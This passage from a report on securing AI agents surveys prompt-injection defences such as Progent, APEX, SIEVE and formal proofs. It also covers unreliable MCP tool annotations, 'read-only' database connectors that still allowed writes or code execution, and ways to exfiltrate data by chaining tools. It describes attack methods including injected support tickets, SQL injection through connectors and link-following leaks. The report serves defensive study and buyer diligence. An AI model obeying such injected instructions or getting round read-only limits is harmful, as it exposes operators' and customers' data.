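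Two other patterns use a separate model without tools. In map-reduce, that model reads each document separately and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers. A hostile document can then distort only the answer for that document. In the dual LLM pattern, the model with tools never reads untrusted text. A second model reads it instead, and ordinary software stores the output in a variable that the first model can pass to a tool but cannot read. The output may still contain text the attacker chose, so the pattern protects the choice of actions better than the content of a message.

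Code-then-execute takes this further. The model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives, so other software can also track where each value came from. Context minimisation is meant to defend against hostile users. The system turns the user's request into, for example, a database query, then deletes the original wording so that it cannot influence the reply.

The paper discusses the loss of usefulness case by case, without measuring it. For instance, an agent that answers questions from a database can no longer look at its results and decide that it needs another query. Two later papers report measurements. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a different defence, tested a simple version of the plan-first approach on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. A model chose the tools it would need, and the software disabled the rest. Attack success fell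 from 17.01% to 0.16%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 88.66% to 21.65%.

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested IPIGuard, which fixes a graph of tool calls in advance. IPIGuard had the lowest attack success rate of the defences compared, 2.81%, but completed only 42.5% of ordinary tasks, while the unprotected agent completed all of them. The paper's benchmark, AgentLure, is especially hard for defences that plan in advance because the agent has to work out what to do from the documents it reads, but many support tickets also require this.

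### Written rules for tool calls

A policy language lets people specify which tool calls an agent may make, in a form that a program can check. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. A policy for the support agent might allow the email tool only when the recipient is the ticket author's address. Progent checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that matches none. This check involves no model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

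The harder problem is deciding who writes the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, even with Progent's checking tools. A policy that suits every task is too loose to stop many attacks. Progent can therefore have a model write a policy from the user's request and revise it as the agent learns more. In one of the paper's examples, the agent finds the user's name on Slack, and the revised policy allows Slack messages only to that name.

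An attacker could try to influence those revisions. *Extending the Formalism* objects that the defence still depends on a model to filter out malicious instructions in tool results. The current version of Progent largely meets this objection with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together. Let $P$ be the set of calls that the present policy allows and $P'$ the set under the proposed one. If

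$$P' \subseteq P$$

the revision only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. An expansion needs approval. Even if an attacker fools the model that writes the revisions, the set of allowed calls can only shrink until somebody approves an expansion.

Shi and colleagues report that 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On AgentDojo, 6% of policy revisions needed approval. *APEX* tested Progent with another model and found a similar attack success rate on AgentDojo, 0.64%. On part of ASB, however, 14.26% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 52.94% of ordinary tasks. *APEX* presents a competing system, so it may not have tuned Progent as carefully as Progent's developers would. Still, a vendor's policy needs its own test on the tasks the agent will do.

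Progent also has a setting that approves every expansion automatically. Turning it on removes the guarantee, so a buyer should ask to see that setting as well as the rules.

### Checking each call against the user's task

*APEX* replaces the changing policy with an "authorization contract", which a model writes from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted content. The contract lists the permitted effects and where the value of each argument may come from. For ticket 4471, it could permit one email, to the address on the account that submitted the ticket. When the agent proposes an action, the system tries to derive it from the contract and the logged results of earlier calls, and refuses the action if it cannot.

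A second mechanism replaces some untrusted values with unique markers that the agent has no reason to use for its task. If a marker appears in a proposed action, the agent has taken a value from a source it should not have used, and *APEX* blocks the action.

With both mechanisms, attack success was 0% on five of six benchmarks and 0.56% on the sixth, which hides malicious instructions in the reusable "skills" that some agents load. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 86.60% of ordinary tasks, compared with 88.66% without the defence. Attack success stayed at 0% under three automated attacks that adapt to the defence. These results are encouraging, but *APEX* reports no trial with human attackers, and the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* also involved human effort.

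The guarantee is explicitly limited to operations that pass through registered interfaces, as Anderson's second requirement would suggest. It also assumes that the contract matches what the user wanted and that the logs of tool results are accurate. When several values fit the contract, a model chooses among them, and the proof assumes that it chooses correctly.

*APEX* also does not prevent harm done through actions the user authorised. The paper's example is a request to reply to an email when the attacker controls only the content of the reply. This is very close to the support agent's normal work. Tasks such as "execute the TODOs in this email" fit the approach poorly because nobody can list the permitted actions in advance.

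SIEVE is more flexible but offers a weaker assurance. It also derives a graph of expected calls from the user's request, and ordinary code approves any call that clearly matches the graph. A second stage scores every other call from 0 to 1. A model's judgment of whether the task needs the action makes up 70% of the score. SIEVE approves the call at 0.8 or above, blocks it at 0.5 or below, and asks the user in between.

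On 320 attacks from AgentLure, SIEVE reduced the attack success rate from 33.1% to 5.94%, while the agent completed 97.5% of ordinary tasks. When another model rewrote the attacks with knowledge of SIEVE's scoring, the success rate rose to 7.5%. Liang and colleagues examined all 19 of the original attacks that succeeded against SIEVE. In each, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, such as a calendar event, and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions. The agent's record contained nothing that could reveal the substitution.

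These are the indistinguishable cases in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument. Liang and colleagues also conclude that the agent would need outside evidence, such as an authenticated copy of the original event.

### What a proof can establish

Unlike a benchmark, a proof can sometimes support the claim that an agent "cannot" do something. Dongol's method compares the deployed agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but reads untrusted text as data and never obeys it. The comparison determines whether an attacker can make the deployed agent do anything the reference agent could not.

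In Dongol's example, an agent must pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the agent follows an instruction in the invoice to change the payee to Mallory, the attacker gains nothing new, because an ordinary invoice naming Mallory as the payee would have had the same result. If the invoice causes the agent to make an additional payment, that is a violation, because the reference agent never pays twice.

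Formally, let $T(\tau)$ be the trusted inputs in a run $\tau$ of the deployed agent, and let $TE(\tau)$ be its trusted inputs and effects in order. The agent has relative integrity if, for any two runs,

$$T(\tau_1)=T(\tau_2)\ \wedge\ TE(\tau_1)\neq TE(\tau_2)\ \Rightarrow\ \exists\,\hat\tau_1,\hat\tau_2:\ TE(\hat\tau_1)=TE(\tau_1)\ \wedge\ TE(\hat\tau_2)=TE(\tau_2)$$

where $\hat\tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_2$ are runs of the reference agent from corresponding starting points. In words, if untrusted content changed what the agent did, some untrusted content must be able to make the reference agent do the same. A companion property, relative security, makes the same comparison for leaks of secrets. Relative robustness is stricter than both together and requires the reference agent to reproduce a leak and its accompanying effects in the same runs.

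The main result for agents is that an agent has all three properties if, when it first reads untrusted content, a monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and no later input restores those tools. This holds for every plan, however often the model follows the attacker's instructions. An injected call can come only after the agent reads untrusted content, and by then the monitor refuses such calls. A refused call has no effect, so the reference agent can match it by doing nothing. Dongol checked the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, software that verifies every logical step.

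The protection depends on when the tools are withdrawn. An agent that reads an email and then a secret fails all three properties if it locks its tools after both reads or between them. Other common defences protect against only one kind of harm. For example, a rule that lets the agent fetch only one approved web address prevents leaks, but an injection can still make the agent fetch that address when nobody asked it to.

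The theorem assumes that the plan, the monitor and the user's inputs can be trusted, and that the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. It does not cover timing, side channels, loss of service or dual LLM agents, in which the second model's answers can carry secrets into a planned call. It also does not count weaknesses that the reference agent shares. The proofs are about simplified models of agents, so a vendor would have to show separately that its product matches the simplified model.

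Withdrawing tools also makes an agent much less useful. An agent that loses its payment tool when it reads a bill cannot pay the bill, and a support agent that loses its email tool when it reads a ticket cannot reply. Narrower rules let the agent do more of its job but provide weaker guarantees. For example, a list of approved payees stops payments to strangers, but an injection can still make the agent pay an approved company twice.

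One of Dongol's cases is a support desk much like the shop's. The agent has a customer's credential and order details, and a model decides whether an incoming email contains that credential. Relative integrity and relative security both hold, but only relative robustness rules out an attacker obtaining any customer's order details with an email that merely persuades the model to accept it.

The weakness has been exploited in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players defend accounts with prompts. One 18-character input got past 43 defences that used 36 different access codes. Dongol selected those 43 because the input worked on them, so they can't be used to estimate its success rate.

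To fix this, the model extracts the credential from the email and ordinary code compares it with the correct one. The property then holds whatever the model does, and honest customers still get replies as long as the extraction is accurate. The shop can handle ticket 4471 the same way. Code takes the customer's identity from the account that submitted the ticket and passes it to the order tool, so nothing written in the ticket can change whose orders the agent sees.

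## Do an agent's tools do what their labels say?

Leaving the refund tool out of the support agent protects the shop only if the remaining tools do nothing beyond their descriptions. If the order lookup also changes records, the agent is not read-only. The model cannot read a tool's code before calling it, so it relies on the tool's description. An MCP server may add labels to that description for how the tool behaves.

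### Four hints and their defaults

MCP introduced these labels, which it calls annotations, in March 2025. Apart from a display title, there are four, each a true-or-false hint. Model Context Protocol's reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* defines them and gives the value a client should assume when one is missing. The last column of the table lists uses that the protocol's maintainers suggest.

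| Hint | Meaning when true | If missing, assume | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not create, update or delete data in any system | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| destructiveHint | The tool can make destructive changes, not only additions | True | Show a warning before the call |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
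| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as web search does | True | Check the result for untrusted content |

By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can write, can destroy data, has a new effect each time it runs and reaches outside parties. These defaults are already cautious, so a label can only give a client that follows them a reason to be less cautious.

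Two of the support agent's tools are hard to label. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so the email tool's developer could set destructiveHint to false under the reference page's definition. But OpenAI asks developers to set it to true when a tool can cause outcomes that are irreversible or hard to reverse, which fits an email that has already reached a customer. For the ticket reader, the difficulty is with openWorldHint, which OpenAI allows to be false for a tool that works only within a private account or workspace. The shop's ticketing system is such a workspace, but strangers write the tickets. A developer could honestly label the ticket reader read-only and closed-world, and it would still deliver prompt injections.

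### How clients use the hints

An older part of the VS Code editor, which will disappear in February 2027, uses readOnlyHint when deciding whether to ask the user before a tool call, and openWorldHint when deciding whether to ask about the result. For its replacement, VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* warns server authors not to assume that readOnlyHint bypasses approval, because annotations "describe behavior, not permission grants". The same label on the same tool can therefore remove a prompt in one part of the editor but not in another.

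*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined how 41 popular open-source clients and developer kits handle an ordinary tool call in their default setup. In 39 of them, setting destructiveHint to true, which marks a tool as potentially destructive, changed nothing. An AI coding agent traced the call through each program's source code, and a second agent from another vendor repeated 20 of the traces and reached the same result each time. Thirty-two programs had no approval step, seven asked before ordinary calls, and one left the decision to a classifier. Only OpenAI's Codex CLI used the tool's annotations to decide. It asks for approval unless a tool is labelled non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world.

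Yao and colleagues then estimated what would happen if clients followed the cautious defaults. They paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 finished applications in their survey. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without enforced human approval. If every application required approval unless the tool was labelled read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. Users would also have to answer many more prompts. For harmless tools that the researchers' scanning software had flagged as destructive, the share of pairs requiring the user to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

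The remaining 5.4% are pairs in which a destructive tool has a reassuring label. Some of these labels may be defensible, since the models that classified the tools sometimes counted reversible actions as destructive. But the scanner missed many destructive tools, and including them raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 programs. Cautious defaults solve the problem of missing labels but don't protect against false ones.

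### Hint or contract

The Model Context Protocol's current specification, *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers published an account of how they reached this rule. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, said the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how a client would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. The compromise was to call all annotations hints, make distrust the default, and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

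Hosmer's position is hard to fault on safety. A careful client changes its behaviour only in response to reassuring labels, and a dishonest server has every reason to send those. A client that ignores them loses some convenience but no protection. The maintainers defend keeping the hints for situations where there is other evidence. For example, a company that runs its own servers behind a login has grounds to believe its own labels, and a policy engine can use a hint as one signal among several. But the maintainers report that most clients trust a server once it is installed. A shop that installs its vendor's server may therefore have accepted all of that server's labels without examining any.

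The maintainers also distinguish a hint from a contract. A hint informs a decision and should stay useful even if some servers get it wrong. A label that is useful only when it is true should be a contract instead, enforced in the authorisation layer, the connection or the running system. For example, they recommend network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool cannot leak data. In the shop, readOnlyHint on the order lookup is a hint, and the database role without write permission is the contract. A hint on one tool also cannot express the risk of using several tools together. A Model Context Protocol interest group is now discussing richer annotations, and its open questions include how annotations should interact with trust.

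A directory that reviews tools before listing them could make their labels more trustworthy. Anthropic requires every tool in its directory to have a title and either readOnlyHint or destructiveHint, whichever applies. According to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, missing annotations account for 30% of rejections. OpenAI requires the labels to be correct and says incorrect or missing labels are a common cause of rejection. A simple program can find missing labels in the list of tools, but a reviewer has to learn what a tool does to find out whether its label is false.

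### How many tools have labels

Two studies from late summer 2026 counted tool annotations in the official MCP registry and got very different results. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) used a snapshot from 27 July. They requested tool lists from all 9,234 servers with an internet address, and 4,838 servers returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. They didn't call any of the tools. Of the tools listed, 26.0% had no annotations.

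For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly selected 400 of 7,258 server packages that users install and run on their own machines, and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a password. The 195 that ran offered 2,766 tools in total, of which 58.8% had no annotations. Of the 194 servers with any tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none.

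Most of the gap between 26.0% and 58.8% comes from one publisher, which supplied 45.0% of the tools in the census and filled in all four hints for each of them. Without that publisher, the census figure rises to 47.2%. The remaining difference may reflect the two populations, since hosted services and local packages have different authors and uses, but neither study tests this. Chance could also contribute. One server in Afsar's sample has 300 tools, more than a tenth of the total, and because servers label either all their tools or none, a few large servers can change the percentage substantially.

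The unlabelled share also depends on how a researcher chooses the servers. It was 41.5% when Afsar used the same method on a hand-picked set of well-known servers. A buyer who looks only at popular servers will underestimate the unlabelled share among the rest.

Many labels in the census also carry little information. Although 65.8% of the tools set destructiveHint, most of those are also labeled read-only, which makes the hint irrelevant. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructiveHint that applied, and 3.1% were labeled destructive. The true share of destructive tools could be much higher, because neither study compared labels with the code behind them.

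### Comparing descriptions with code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, made a comparison of this kind in June, though for the written descriptions and not the four hints. For each tool, let $\Phi_{claim}$ be the functions its description conveys and $\Phi_{act}$ the functions its code performs. Let $\Psi_{claim}$ and $\Psi_{act}$ be the side effects that the description discloses and that the code produces. The description and code are inconsistent if

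$$(\Phi_{claim} \neq \Phi_{act}) \ \vee\ (\Psi_{act} \nsubseteq \Psi_{claim})$$

A tool's functions must match its description exactly, so a tool that does less than described is inconsistent. But its side effects only have to stay within what the description discloses, so a tool passes even if it never makes a write that its description mentions.

The researchers built a program, DCIChecker, to apply this definition without running the tools' code. It first collects the code that would run when the agent calls a tool, following calls to helper functions up to three levels deep and noting sensitive operations such as network requests. It then prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to compare the code with the description twice, once to judge whether they are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the answers disagree, it prompts the model a third time to weigh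 the two explanations and decide.

On 400 real tools that the researchers checked by hand, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistent ones. The second alone found all of them, but more than a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent. With all three steps, DCIChecker was wrong about 8 of the 200 tools it had labeled inconsistent and 5 of the 200 it had labeled consistent.

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description to check. It flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent with their descriptions, which is 9.9% of all the tools and 11.2% of those it could check. There were 775 servers (35%) with at least one inconsistent tool, and 183 of those servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

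The checker is probably less thorough than its published error rates suggest. Shi, Zhang and colleagues report that it finds 97.5% of inconsistent tools, but half of their hand-checked sample came from tools it had already flagged. In the full collection, it passed 15,123 tools. If 5 in 200 of those are inconsistent, as in the sample, it missed about 380 and its detection rate is closer to 83%. About 13% of the tools with descriptions would then be inconsistent. The estimate is rough because it rests on five errors, but it suggests that the published share of inconsistent tools is too low.

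### What the mismatches are

A buyer worried about hidden writes will find the breakdown more reassuring than the total. Mismatches of function make up 75.2% of the cases. The most common kind, at 35.4%, is a description that promises something the code cannot do. An agent that relies on such a tool may fail at its task but usually does not exceed its limits. The other 24.8% are undeclared side effects, found in about 470 tools, or just under 3% of those checked. These include data leaks and heavy use of computing resources as well as writes.

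However, each case counts only under its main type, and some mismatches of function also involve side effects. One tool was described as running queries "safely" on a database of salaries, but its code ran any query it received and saved the changes. That is an overclaim, and it is also exactly the failure that a read-only limit should prevent. Another tool placed orders on a financial exchange. According to its description, a prompt would require the user's explicit approval first, but the code submitted the order directly. A third was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service.

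Shi, Zhang and colleagues do not assume bad intent. A developer can change the code and forget to update the description, or describe a feature before building it. The buyer is affected the same way whether or not the mismatch is deliberate, because a model given the description "requires explicit user approval" cannot detect that the approval step is missing.

A buyer with access to a server's source code can have somebody read it or run a checker of this kind. But in Afsar's count of the registry on 22 August, 49.7% of the 24,135 servers were available only as hosted services. A buyer can see the code for these servers only if the publisher releases it separately, and the publisher can change the tool after the buyer has approved it. If the order lookup is a hosted tool, the shop's database role still blocks its writes. But it would take a network limit on the machine that runs the tool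 to stop it from sending the orders to somebody else, as the PDF converter did with its users' files, and that machine belongs to the publisher.

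## Why have read-only modes let writes through?

Database connectors are the best-documented case of software labelled read-only that still allowed writes. A connector is an MCP server that takes a query from an agent, runs it on a database and returns the result. Most of these databases use SQL, a language in which a query consists of one or more statements, such as one that reads rows or one that deletes them. Since 2025, security researchers have shown that many connectors would run statements that write data even in read-only mode.

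### Three ways to enforce "read-only"

A connector can inspect the text of each query and refuse any that appears to write. It can also wrap the query in a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of statements that the database handles as a unit, and the database refuses changes to its tables while a read-only one is open. Or it can log in with a role that has no write permission. A role is a database account with its own list of permissions, called grants.

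A connector that inspects text has to predict what the database will do with it. Let $W$ be the set of queries that would change something if they ran, and $B$ the set that the connector blocks. The connector is read-only if

$$W \subseteq B$$

The developer writes the rule for $B$ in advance, but $W$ depends on the database. Many databases let their owners store functions, and a query that looks like a read can call a function that updates a table. The same query text may therefore only read data in one database but change it in another. The connector could refuse every function call it doesn't recognise, but that would also block many legitimate reads.

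In a read-only transaction, the database itself rejects writes, but only while the transaction is open. The connection's role still has permission to write, so a statement that runs after the transaction ends can change data.

When the agent connects through a role without write permission, the database enforces the limit by checking the role's grants whenever a statement touches a table. Rewording the query cannot add a grant, so a mistake in the connector does not give the agent write access to the tables.

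Developers still rely on the weaker methods, partly because the customer chooses the account. *讓 AI Agent 唯讀連 PostgreSQL* (libredb, 2026), a Chinese forum post by the maintainer of an open-source database tool, explains that users enter their own database login and the tool has to work out whether that login has few permissions. Another reason is convenience. The restricted mode of Postgres MCP Pro, a connector, was supposed to make agents safe in production without a separate read-only role, but in September 2026 Forkast reported a flaw in the connector that affects every version up to 0.3.0.

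### The Postgres reference server

Anthropic released a reference connector for PostgreSQL, an open-source database, in November 2024. It ran each query inside a read-only transaction. As Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains, the connector also accepted several statements in one request, and one of them could end the transaction. Any statements after it ran with all the permissions of the connector's database role. In Datadog's demonstration, a single request deleted every table.

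Datadog calls this a classic SQL injection, a flaw in which text from a user changes what a database query does. In a conventional application, developers prevent it by writing the query themselves and letting the user supply only certain values. Agents often get tools that run whatever SQL the model writes, although a narrow tool such as the support agent's order lookup needs only a customer number.

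The flaw was in the connector's first release, on 19 November 2024. A security researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog, unaware of that report, submitted its own report and a patch on 1 April 2025. On 9 April it sent the patch to Zed Industries, which maintained a separate copy of the connector, and Zed released a corrected version the same day. Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May, six months after the first report, and that day archived the connector with other servers it considered not ready for production.

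However, Anthropic had not released the corrected code as a package when Datadog published its study in August. The flawed package was still getting about 21,000 downloads a week, and a ready-to-run image of the connector another 1,000. Automated systems account for some downloads, so these figures are not user counts. A vendor who had installed the latest package from the original publisher would have been running the flawed code.

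Datadog recommends a restricted role in any case. Such a role would have prevented the deletion, but it would not have protected the database session's settings. The connector reused a pool of open connections, so a setting changed in one call stayed in force for the next, even if that call came from another user. Datadog showed that one request could cut the time limit for queries to a millisecond. Any slower query on the same connection then failed until the connector replaced the connection, which by default happened only after it had been idle for ten seconds.

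This changes no table, so denying write permission does not prevent it. The support agent's order lookups would fail, which is a nuisance but does not break the read-only promise. Datadog's patch dealt with both problems by making the connector reject requests with more than one statement and discard the connection after every call.

Shared session settings can do more harm when a vendor keeps several customers' data in one database. *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026), a guide by the founder of the database software company Draxlr, describes systems that record the current customer in a session setting and use it to filter every query. If the setting outlasts the request, it can apply to another customer's request that reuses the connection. One customer's agent could then read another customer's data, even though the agent is still read-only.

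### Lists of forbidden commands

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, publishes a Postgres connector that is read-only by default. The connector checked each query against a list of forbidden commands. AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reported on 4 September 2026 that the list was incomplete. Someone with no login could put SQL in content, such as a support ticket, that an authorised user later submitted through the connector, and the connector might then modify data. Version 1.1.7 fixes the flaw.

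A technical write-up also titled *CVE-2026-85787* compares the old code with the new. The old list blocked the command that changes a session's settings but missed a function that does the same thing. It also did not recognise some names written in an alternative notation. The connector tidied each query before checking it, which could remove a sign of tampering that the check was meant to detect. The new version closes these gaps, but its longer list may still be incomplete.

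AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), published five days after the first bulletin, describes a more serious flaw in the same component. PostgreSQL lets highly privileged roles start programs on the machine that hosts the database, and the connector's read-only mode did not block every request to do so. An attacker might therefore have run operating-system commands on that machine. The flaw affected only customers who ran their own PostgreSQL server and had given the connector a superuser role, which bypasses nearly all permission checks, or a role with the right to run programs. Version 1.1.7 fixes this flaw too.

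A read-only transaction would not have helped those customers. When libredb tested PostgreSQL 18, a superuser inside a read-only transaction could still write files and run programs on the server. The transaction protects the database's tables but not the server's files or programs.

In both bulletins, AWS calls a role with minimal privileges "the strongest control". For read-only use, it recommends granting the role permission to connect, use the relevant schema (a named group of tables), and read its tables. It also recommends making the role's transactions read-only by default. It warns against connecting as a superuser or the database's main administrator, since those accounts can read stored credentials and end other users' sessions.

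AWS recommends keeping the blocklist as a second layer. This is sensible because the blocklist can stop a bad query before it reaches the database, but it is a mistake to treat it as the limit itself. Vivek adds that a rise in refused queries can alert an operator to an attack.

AWS's connectors for other databases had similar flaws. In August, AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026) reported that a query tool for its DocumentDB database could write in read-only mode because the check overlooked query steps that save their results. In September, AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reported that comments inside a query could bypass the check in its MySQL connector. That bulletin describes read-only mode as "a best-effort safeguard" and the database user's permissions as the effective boundary. A vendor who builds on that connector and advertises "read-only" because the mode is on promises more than AWS does.

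Another publisher, ExecuteAutomation, made a simpler mistake. Its connector checked only how a query began, according to OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. A harmful statement could therefore follow a harmless one in the same query. Even a single read could call a built-in function with side effects, such as ending other users' sessions. The entry lists no fixed version.

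ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, had a tool with "readonly" in its name. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026), the tool checked the first word of a query and searched the rest for forbidden text. Sawicki, who reported the flaw, explains in a post also titled *CVE-2026-48774* that the tool then sent the original text over a connection that accepted several statements. Datadog had described nearly the same weakness ten months earlier.

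Some connectors also fail to check who is calling. The security company Akamai found missing authentication among the flaws in its study of database connectors. An attacker who can call a connector directly does not need to fool an agent first.

### Hildebrand's surveys

The cases so far could be a few careless projects in a large field. Maximilian Hildebrand, a penetration tester, looked at the question more systematically. By Vivek's account, Hildebrand published a series in July 2026 that found ways around the read-only limit in 14 SQL connectors. The failures fell into three classes:

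- **Incomplete blocklists.** The connector blocked the obvious write commands but missed others, including one that can change a database user's password.
- **Insufficient validation.** The connector allowed several statements in one query, or missed a write inside a more complex statement.
- **Unsafe handling of arguments.** The connector pasted the tool's arguments directly into SQL, so an argument could change the meaning of the query.

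The last class matters for narrow tools like the support agent's order lookup. Limiting the tool's input to a customer number protects the shop only if the connector treats that number strictly as a value.

In at least one case, a combination of flaws allowed Hildebrand to run code on a PostgreSQL server. The official connector for the MariaDB database was also on the list. Its project page, GitHub's *MCP MariaDB Server*, advertises "safe, read-only SQL queries". It also lists tools for creating and managing vector stores, which are collections of data for similarity search. As with Supabase's older flag, "read-only" describes only the SQL queries.

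The details in Vivek's article deserve some caution because it misdates the Datadog study by eight months and Draxlr sells a hosted alternative to these connectors. However, Hildebrand's own summary of a later talk, *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)* (2026), supports the main finding. He reports examining 19 connectors and finding vulnerabilities in 18, each within 30 minutes. One danger he describes is an attacker using a customer service chatbot to change product prices.

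The summary does not explain how Hildebrand chose the 19 connectors, so the result is not an estimate of the failure rate among connectors in general. The 30-minute figure may be more useful to a buyer than the 18, because an attacker with similar skills would need little time, and so would a vendor who wanted to check the claim before making it.

### What a database role leaves open

Vivek calls a role with only read grants the one layer that "fails safe". This is correct for direct writes to tables, which such a role would have blocked in all three of Hildebrand's classes. But it doesn't stop an agent from leaking data through reads alone, and it can be weaker than the name "read-only" suggests.

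One reason is that grants are easy to misjudge. LibreDB Studio, libredb's tool, refuses to connect if the role is a superuser or belongs to any of three built-in roles that can reach the server's files or programs. But libredb points out that an administrator can also give a role direct permission to call a function that reads server files, and that role would still pass all four checks. Stored functions create the same problem for writes. PostgreSQL lets a function run with its owner's permissions, so a role that cannot change the orders table may be able to call a function that changes it.

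The database software can have flaws. The Hacker News' *Researcher Demonstrates Database RCE Exploits Affecting PostgreSQL, MySQL and Oracle* (2026) reported work that Zheng Yu of the security firm Depthfirst published on 18 November. Yu showed that accounts with no access to any application table could run code on PostgreSQL, MySQL and ClickHouse servers. Grants determine which tables an account may use, but the database's own code processes every query, and Yu exploited memory errors in that code. On PostgreSQL, the account needed only the right to create temporary objects, which roles have by default.

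Roles are still a reasonable choice, because exploiting a memory error takes far more skill than getting a query past a blocklist. The database publishers have fixed all the flaws, nobody has independently reproduced the full attacks, and The Hacker News reports no sign of their use against real systems. But whether an agent can write now depends on the database's version as well as the role's grants. PostgreSQL 18 users, for example, need version 18.7 or later, because earlier ones lack the fix of 12 November.

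### What a buyer can ask to see

The most useful document is a list of the role's grants, produced by the database rather than the connector. For the support agent, the list should show permission to connect, to use one schema and to read the orders table. It should also show the roles this one belongs to, the functions it may call and any rights it has by default, such as creating temporary objects. The list should say whether the role is a superuser, since that would make the other entries irrelevant.

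The list of grants also needs a date, because grants can change. LibreDB Studio checks a role only when it opens a connection, and libredb acknowledges that connections that have passed the check stay in use even if the role is later given more permissions. Similarly, a buyer who sees the grants only once, before signing a contract, won't see later changes. The shop could list the grants again at intervals, or have the database record every change to them.

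The buyer should then ask for the connector's name and exact version, and for the database version. The vendor's own product number is not enough, because the product may contain someone else's connector or a modified copy of one. AWS asks customers to make sure modified copies include its fixes. The table lists the connectors discussed here whose affected versions are public.

| Connector | How it enforced "read-only" | Affected versions |
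|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Postgres reference server | Read-only transaction | Every released package as of August 2025; Zed's copy has a fix from 0.1.4 |
| ExecuteAutomation database server | Check of how the query begins | Up to 1.1.0 |
| ProxySQL's read-only tool | Check of the first word and a blocklist | 3.0.0 to 3.0.8 |
| Postgres MCP Pro | Restricted mode | Up to 0.3.0 |
| AWS DocumentDB connector | Check for write operations | Before 1.0.12 |
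| AWS Postgres connector | Blocklist | Before 1.1.7 |
| AWS MySQL connector | Check of the query text | Up to 1.0.21; AWS recommends 1.0.23 or later |

Finally, the buyer can ask for the connector's advisory history, including when each flaw was reported, fixed and made public. These dates can be far apart. AWS fixed a flaw in its Postgres connector with version 1.1.7, released on 25 June 2026, but published the first bulletin about it ten weeks later. A vendor who waited for the bulletin instead of updating promptly ran the flawed version for those ten weeks.

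A long history of advisories is not necessarily a bad sign. AWS's bulletins show that outsiders examine its connectors and that AWS publishes the results. A connector with no advisories may be sound, or nobody may have examined it. Hildebrand broke 18 connectors and needed at most half an hour for each, so a vendor with a clean record should be able to name someone who has spent at least that long trying to break its connector.

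## How can permitted actions add up to a forbidden one?

In tool chaining, permitted tool calls combine to produce an effect that none of them has alone. For example, the support agent is allowed to read tickets, read orders and answer customers. Even if its database role blocks every write and its tools all work as described, a hostile ticket could cause the model to use those three steps to send another customer's address to someone with no right to it.

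### Leaks without an email tool

An agent may still be able to send data out after its email tool is removed. When it opens a web page, it sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and that address can contain data. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", calls the ways to send data out "almost limitless" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). They include a request to another program, an image that loads from an outside site, and a link that the user clicks later.

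Anthropic designed Claude's page-reading tool so that an injected instruction could not make it open a new address containing private data. Willison (2026) explains in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a web search had returned. But it also followed links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could offer Claude a set of links and learn private details from which ones Claude followed. Claude remembers earlier conversations, and Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

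The blogger dyb points out in *The Read-Only Lie* that the tool could only make read requests. A vendor could honestly have called it read-only.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can take instructions from an attacker's text, fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

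The support agent gets untrusted content from the ticket reader and private data from the order lookup, and it can send data out through the email tool. Allowing replies only to the ticket's author doesn't help against a hostile customer, because that customer is the author. Limiting the order lookup to the author's own orders does help. Whether data counts as private depends on who the attacker is, and a customer's own orders aren't private from that customer.

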